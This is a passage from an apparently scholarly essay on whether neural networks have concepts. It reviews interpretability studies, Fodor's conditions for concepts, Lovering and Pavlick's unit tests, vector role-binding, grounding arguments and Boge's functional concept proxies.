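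Freiesleben doubts that single units represent human concepts. On this view, a part of a network represents a concept if it is active for instances of the concept and if removing or altering it changes what the network can do with the concept. In 2017 David Bau and colleagues compared the region of a picture where a unit was most active with the region people had labelled as, for example, "airplane" or "grass". They divided the area the two regions shared by the total area they covered, and counted any result above 4% as a match. Two regions of 100 pixels each match if they share only 8 pixels, because 8/192 is 4.2%. The best examples shown reached only 30%. In one network, up to 37 units matched "airplane". Removing the units that mattered to a category typically lowered accuracy on that category by about 8%, but by 50% in one extreme case.

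Those figures come from image classifiers. Neurons in language models now seem easier to interpret, but the evidence on removing them is similar. Six neurons together helped a model predict what comes after the word "an", and deleting any one of them did almost no damage.

An automatic door also sorts people from empty doorways, and few would credit it with the concept of a person.

### Inferring that a cat has a liver

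Someone who has the concept of a cat can look at a photograph of one and infer that it is an animal and has a liver. Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, uses such inferences to distinguish a concept's meaning from its extension, the set of things it applies to. A classifier learns from labelled examples, which are only part of the extension. The people who labelled them relied on the concept's meaning, and a network has some of that meaning only if it represents some of the inferences.

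Räz finds some evidence that image classifiers draw inferences between concepts. Bau and colleagues' network had learned to label scenes such as "airfield" and "hangar", and one of its units seemed to detect aeroplanes, although "airplane" was not among the labels. The network had apparently learned that aeroplanes are relevant to both scenes. This is a limited kind of inference, because it concerns what tends to appear in the same photograph rather than what must be true, as when we infer that something is an animal because it is a cat. A classifier trained only on pictures and labels has also had no opportunity to learn that cats have livers.

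Räz points out that the unit may detect a shiny tube with horizontal bars rather than an aeroplane. The philosopher W. V. Quine raised the same problem about translation. Someone who hears a foreign word whenever a rabbit runs past can't tell from this alone whether the word means "rabbit" or "rabbit parts". Automatic labelling doesn't help, since it picks the best match from a fixed list that may not include the right description.

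Räz recommends checking whether several methods with different weaknesses find the same concept. Matching results would be some evidence for that concept, but all the methods Räz reviews depend on examples, so they could all identify "aeroplane" and be wrong in the same way. Räz also suggests a better remedy, which is to build artificial pictures with both the parts and the whole labelled, so that researchers know which properties are present.

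Language models do far better on this demand. They can say that cats are animals and have livers, and draw further conclusions from both facts. But they sometimes define a concept correctly and then misuse it, so they don't always apply the inferences they can state.

### Combining concepts

Under Gareth Evans's generality constraint, a person who can think that Tom is happy and that Ann is tall must also be able to think that Tom is tall. Jerry Fodor's related requirement, compositionality, is that the content of a complex thought must come from the contents of its parts, as "grey car" gets its meaning from "grey" and "car".

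In 1998, Fodor set five conditions for concepts. They must act as mental causes and effects, apply to things in the world, and be parts of thoughts and of other concepts. Many of them must be learned, and different people must be able to share them. *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks* (Lovering and Pavlick, 2022) assumes that the learning condition is met and turns the other conditions into four tests.

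The researchers made pictures of simple shapes in 18 classes, with 1,000 training pictures per class. Each class combined one of three layouts (horizontal, vertical or ring), one of three shapes (rectangle, oval or polygon) and a clean or fuzzy edge. The classes had invented names, such as "dax" for a horizontal arrangement of ovals with clean edges. They tested five image networks, three already trained on large collections and two trained from scratch.

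| Test | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding | The label follows the defining properties when everything else in the picture stays the same | Passed, with about 98% correct |
| Same type | A detector for "vertical" also works in classes it wasn't trained on | Passed, with around 75% correct in the harder version |
| Modularity | After layout is erased from the activations, shape and edge can still be detected | Largely passed |
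| Causation | After layout is erased, the network can no longer tell classes apart by layout | Failed by all five networks |

Whether the networks passed depended partly on their training. In the harder version of the second test, the detector learned "vertical" from a single class, and it did better when it had seen many classes. When the researchers gave each class a colour that matched in 99% of training pictures, and then varied the colours freely, the three pretrained networks fell to about 75% on the first test, where guessing would give 5.6%. People also made mistakes in a separate study with 150 participants, where the majority's answer matched the intended label 63% of the time. The mismatches arose mainly because clean and fuzzy edges were hard to tell apart.

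The failed test matters most for Fodor, because it is meant to show that the parts of a concept affect what the network does. A detector could find "horizontal" in the activations, but the network could still tell a dax from its vertical counterpart after the information the detector used was erased. This is another case of information that is readable but perhaps not used. There are at least two other explanations. The network may form a separate representation of "dax" as a whole and take its label from that, or it may store layout more than once. Suppose two numbers in the activation vector are both 1 for horizontal and −1 for vertical. If the detector reads only the first and the label depends only on the second, erasing the first would reduce the detector to chance but leave the label unchanged, even though the network still uses layout.

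Lovering and Pavlick couldn't rule this out. Their method erased only one direction per property, and when they erased more, the networks became worse at everything. They also checked whether the networks represent the parts in earlier layers and then build the whole from them. Shape and layout did become readable before the classes. But if a network built "dax" from its parts, a mistake about the shape should have produced the matching mistake about the class. In most of the networks, the two kinds of mistake rarely coincided before the final layer.

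Interventions have been more successful in newer experiments on language models. When researchers turned up a feature for addition in Claude 3 Sonnet, the model added two numbers that it should have multiplied. The feature therefore had the kind of causal role that Lovering and Pavlick failed to find. Editing the country that a model assigned to a city often changed the continent it assigned too, as Fodor would want, though the continent can't always have followed from the country.

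"Horizontal and oval and clean" is also an easy combination, because order doesn't matter. "The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" have the same parts and different meanings. If a network represented each sentence by adding up its word vectors, it would confuse the two. Piantadosi, Muller and colleagues, in *Why concepts are (probably) vectors* (2024), describe a method that avoids this problem by tying each word to its role. Take four vectors:

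dog = (1, 1, −1, −1)
man = (1, −1, 1, −1)
biter = (1, 1, 1, −1)
bitten = (1, 1, −1, 1)

To record that the dog bit the man, multiply "dog" by "biter" entry by entry, multiply "man" by "bitten" in the same way, and add the results:

(1, 1, −1, 1) + (1, −1, −1, −1) = (2, 0, −2, 0)

If the man bit the dog, the sum is (2, 0, 2, 0). We can find out who did the biting in the first case by multiplying its sum, (2, 0, −2, 0), by "biter", which gives (2, 0, −2, 0) again. We then compare this result with "dog" and "man" by multiplying corresponding entries and adding the products. The total is 4 for "dog" and 0 for "man", so the dog did the biting. With thousands of dimensions, random vectors work almost as well, and one vector can hold many such facts.

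This answers the old objection that vectors can't have the structure of thoughts, but it doesn't show that language models use such a code. Shani (2026), in *From Found to Designed*, argues that nothing in the models' design makes features combine by reusable rules, and that the models often rely on memorised patterns and do worse on problems with more steps. Shani's evidence for the last point dates from 2023, and models have since become much better at long chains of reasoning. But success at such tasks doesn't show how a model combines its representations internally.

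### Being about cats, and being wrong about them

If a state in a network is about cats, its activation in response to a fox should count as a mistake. Correlation alone doesn't provide a standard for such mistakes, just as it doesn't in Fodor's example of a horse mistaken for a cow in bad light.

*The physics of representation* (Poldrack, 2020) argues that the states of image networks are genuine representations. A grey photograph with 1.5 million pixels and 256 possible levels per pixel is one of 256^1,500,000 possible pictures, far too many for any system to learn a response to each. A network that labels new photographs correctly must therefore have and use internal states that reflect how the world is structured. The argument is convincing, but it doesn't establish what a given state represents. Poldrack describes the same difficulty in the brain. One region responds strongly to faces,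 and some researchers think it handles faces specifically. Others think it handles whatever a person is expert at telling apart, since it also responds to cars in car experts and to birds in bird-watchers.

Fred Dretske and Ruth Millikan proposed that a state's history supplies the missing standard for error. A heart can fail at pumping because hearts were selected to pump. Similarly, if learning or evolution kept a state because it indicated cats, its function is to indicate cats, and activating it for a fox is an error. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) reports an argument by Mollo and Millière that language models' internal states can have such functions because training is a kind of selection.

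The account works well for a classifier's output but less well for its internal states. Training penalised the fruit network for a high banana score on a picture of a lemon, so such a score is a mistake. But a unit for bananas and a unit for yellow curved things on white paper would have lowered the loss equally, so the training history doesn't favour either description. Philosophers have the same problem with frogs, which snap at small dark moving things. Evolution may have selected the state that triggers the snap because it indicated flies, food, or small dark moving things.

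Language models add a complication, because training rewards them for predicting the next word of false sentences as well as true ones. The function of a Golden Gate Bridge feature may therefore be to help predict text about the bridge. Some activations could still be mistaken, for example if the text is about another bridge. Steering made Claude falsely describe itself as the bridge, but researchers had forced that activation, so the example doesn't show what makes an ordinary activation wrong.

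Beckmann and Queloz also mention a weaker view, on which a system has a concept if other people can judge its use of the concept right or wrong. Language models meet this condition, but so does a thermometer, because people can judge its readings right or wrong.

Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, argue more generally that a model's success on a fixed set of questions can't establish that it has grasped a concept. They draw on the philosopher Saul Kripke, who imagined someone who has only ever added numbers below 57. That person's answers fit ordinary addition, but they also fit a rule that gives 5 whenever either number is 57 or more, so the answers don't determine which rule the person was following. Barman and colleagues propose tests of whether a model can extend a rule in a principled way.

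Kripke originally raised his problem about people, so it isn't a reason to deny concepts only to models. We accept a few correct answers as evidence that a person has a concept because, as Mancoridis and colleagues argue, people's misunderstandings take a limited number of forms. Nobody has yet listed the forms that models' misunderstandings take.

### Learning about cats from text alone

Another objection applies to models trained only on text. Someone who knows no Chinese can look up a word in a Chinese dictionary, then look up the words in its definition, and continue forever without learning what any of the words refers to. A text-only model seems to be in the same position, because it relates "cat" to "whiskers" and "purr" but has never encountered a cat.

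Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reply that a word's meaning comes from its conceptual role, meaning its relations to other internal states. Piantadosi and colleagues illustrate this with fractions. A computer can store a fraction as a pair of whole numbers and add two pairs by the rule

(a, b) + (c, d) = (ad + cb, bd)

The rule for adding fractions gives (1, 2) + (1, 3) = (5, 6), since a half plus a third is five sixths. The first number in each pair is the numerator only because of how the rules for adding and multiplying treat it. Many everyday concepts seem to work this way. Most of what people know about postage stamps is how they relate to letters, payment and delivery.

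Text can also convey a surprising amount about the senses. GPT-3's similarity judgements for colour words reproduced the circle found in people's judgements, and its judgements of pitch also had a human-like structure. But the circle doesn't determine which point on it is red. If twelve colours are evenly spaced around it and all move one place clockwise, the distances between them stay the same. A model can distinguish red from orange through other connections, such as "blood is red", but these are also connections between words.

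Whether connections among representations are enough for a concept depends on the theory of meaning. Conceptual role theorists hold that a representation gets its meaning from these connections, so a model with enough of the right ones has the concept of red. Dretske and Millikan also require a suitable connection to red things. Text-only models may have an indirect connection, since the people who wrote the text had seen red things. Piantadosi and colleagues suggest that this may make the models' representations easy to link to the world later. The indirect connection doesn't fully replace perception, because models trained on text recovered the non-sensory parts of human concepts much better than the sensory parts.

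Many current language models also learn from pictures, so the dictionary comparison no longer fits them. Cats in front of a camera directly affect an image classifier's states, but those states play hardly any of the role that the concept of a cat plays in human thought.

### Sharing a concept

Fodor held that two people share a concept only if they have tokens of literally the same type. Otherwise they couldn't agree or disagree about cats, since each would be thinking about something slightly different.

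The requirement that different people can share a concept is difficult for the conceptual role theory to meet. A zoologist connects "cat" to facts about teeth and evolution that a child has never heard of. If every connection is part of the concept, the child and the zoologist have different concepts. A defender could reply that similar roles are enough, but then sharing becomes a matter of degree, and a model could also share a concept with people to some degree. The best evidence of this is that people, image models and language models group kinds of things in broadly similar ways, though not always on the same basis.

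Shani takes a stricter view. Human concepts stay stable across encounters and between people, while only some of the features that sparse autoencoders find recur when researchers retrain them. Shani infers that much of the structure found in language models is specific to individual models. But in the experiments Shani relies on, researchers trained several autoencoders on the same language model. The instability they found was in the autoencoders, and the language model's own representations could still be stable. Shani also makes a more general complaint that is harder to dispute, which is that researchers have no agreed criterion for telling a concept that a model really represents from a feature that merely correlates with one.

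### Concepts or stand-ins

Boge (2024) argues in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem* that networks have something slightly less than concepts. Boge starts from a modest theory of concepts, on which animals can have them. In an example from the philosopher Elisabeth Camp, a dog treats a second dog sometimes as a hunting partner and sometimes as a threat, and always treats a third dog as a threat. The simplest explanation is that the first dog represents individuals and roles separately and can recombine these representations. The parrot Alex could say whether two unfamiliar objects matched in colour or in shape, which suggests that it represented colour and shape as distinct properties.

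A functional concept proxy does everything a concept would do in one set of tasks, but not in some other task. Boge's main evidence that networks have only proxies is that small changes to a task reveal connections the network hasn't learned. A classifier may recognise dogs without having learned how being a dog depends on legs, fur and ears, and then fail on a picture where that dependence matters. A proxy may also be connected to something meaningless, such as the noise in an altered picture.

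Boge adds that people can keep enriching a concept. Biology students may start with only a vague idea that epigenetics is related to genetics, then connect it to more and more of what they learn. Boge thinks that training a network to minimise one fixed loss is unlikely to give its representations this flexibility.

These arguments are persuasive for image classifiers, except that some of the apparently meaningless noise turned out to be a real regularity in photographs. They are weaker for current language models, because predicting the next word well requires connecting each subject to many others, even though it is also a single objective. Boge foresaw that models with several kinds of input might make it more defensible to credit networks with concepts. The definition also doesn't say which kinds of failure count against a network. Not every kind can, since a person can have the concept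 of a triangle and be unable to prove anything about triangles.

Boge's stand-ins can also surpass human concepts. A network might make reliable predictions from features that no scientist has a concept for, but be unable to explain them. Boge calls this the "Actually Smart Hans Problem", after Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language.

Beckmann and Queloz are more willing to speak of understanding in language models. They distinguish three levels of it. The lowest is conceptual understanding, which a model has when a feature unites the different ways one thing can appear. The next is knowing facts that connect features, such as that Michael Jordan is a basketball player. The highest is finding a principle that explains many facts.

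One of Beckmann and Queloz's examples is a feature for eyes, which is active for descriptions of eyes in several languages, the colon in ":)" and lines of code that draw eyes. These inputs share no word or shape, so the feature can't be detecting a particular word or shape. Beckmann and Queloz also require a feature to help produce the model's behaviour, and they count steering as evidence that the bridge feature does. They call features "functionally analogous" to human concepts, and note that models also rely on memorised phrases and crude shortcuts.

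Beckmann and Queloz's position is close to Boge's view that a network has something that plays a concept's role in some tasks. They differ mainly over how many roles something must play to count as a concept. They also focus on different systems, with most of Boge's detailed evidence coming from image networks and most of Beckmann and Queloz's from language models.

### One word for several things

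The philosopher Edouard Machery argued in 2009 that "concept" doesn't name a single kind of thing. A person may have a prototype of a cat, memories of particular cats, and a small theory about what makes something a cat. These have different structures, and people use them for different tasks. Machery concluded that psychologists should stop using the word "concept". *What Machine Learning Tells Us About the Mathematical Structure of Concepts* (Otsuka, 2024) divides theories of concepts into four families, based on abstraction, similarity, function and invariance, each with its own mathematics.

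If Machery is right, "Does this network have the concept of a cat?" is several questions, and a network could have a good prototype of a cat but no theory of cats. Piantadosi and colleagues accept that concepts seem to be rules, definitions, graded categories and relations all at once, but propose that each concept is one vector in long-term memory, which the mind transforms in different ways to judge similarity, list features or produce a definition. This would also explain concepts that people make up on the spot, such as things to save from a burning house, because a phrase can have a vector just as a word can.

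The two views lead to different predictions about models. If a model uses one vector for every task, altering that vector should change how the model sorts cats, defines them and reasons about them. If it uses separate representations for different tasks, one ability could fail while the others still work. Some models define a concept correctly and then misapply it, which is some evidence for separate representations, though a single vector with a faulty transformation for one task would produce the same result.

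The vector theory can't by itself show that networks have concepts, because any list of numbers is a vector and even an untrained network produces vectors. Piantadosi and colleagues say that a vector gets its meaning from its role in a larger computation, so their theory still requires examining what the network does with the vector.

Some definitions of a concept can exclude neural networks without any study of how they work. Shea describes concepts as elements of "deliberate conscious thoughts". On a strict reading, a system that isn't conscious has no concepts, however well it sorts and reasons. Boge thinks there is little evidence that present networks are conscious, but doesn't rest the case on this, because a rich enough definition would settle the question in advance.

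It is fairly easy to say whether an ordinary image classifier has the concept of a cat. It can sort cats and may represent some of their parts, but it can't infer that they have livers or use "cat" in a new thought, so it has the concept only if a concept requires little more than sorting. For a current language model, the answer depends much more on the theory. People who think meaning is conceptual role have good reason to say that the model has many concepts. Those who require contact with cats will want to know whether it has learned from pictures, and those who require consciousness will say it lacks the concept unless they think it is conscious.
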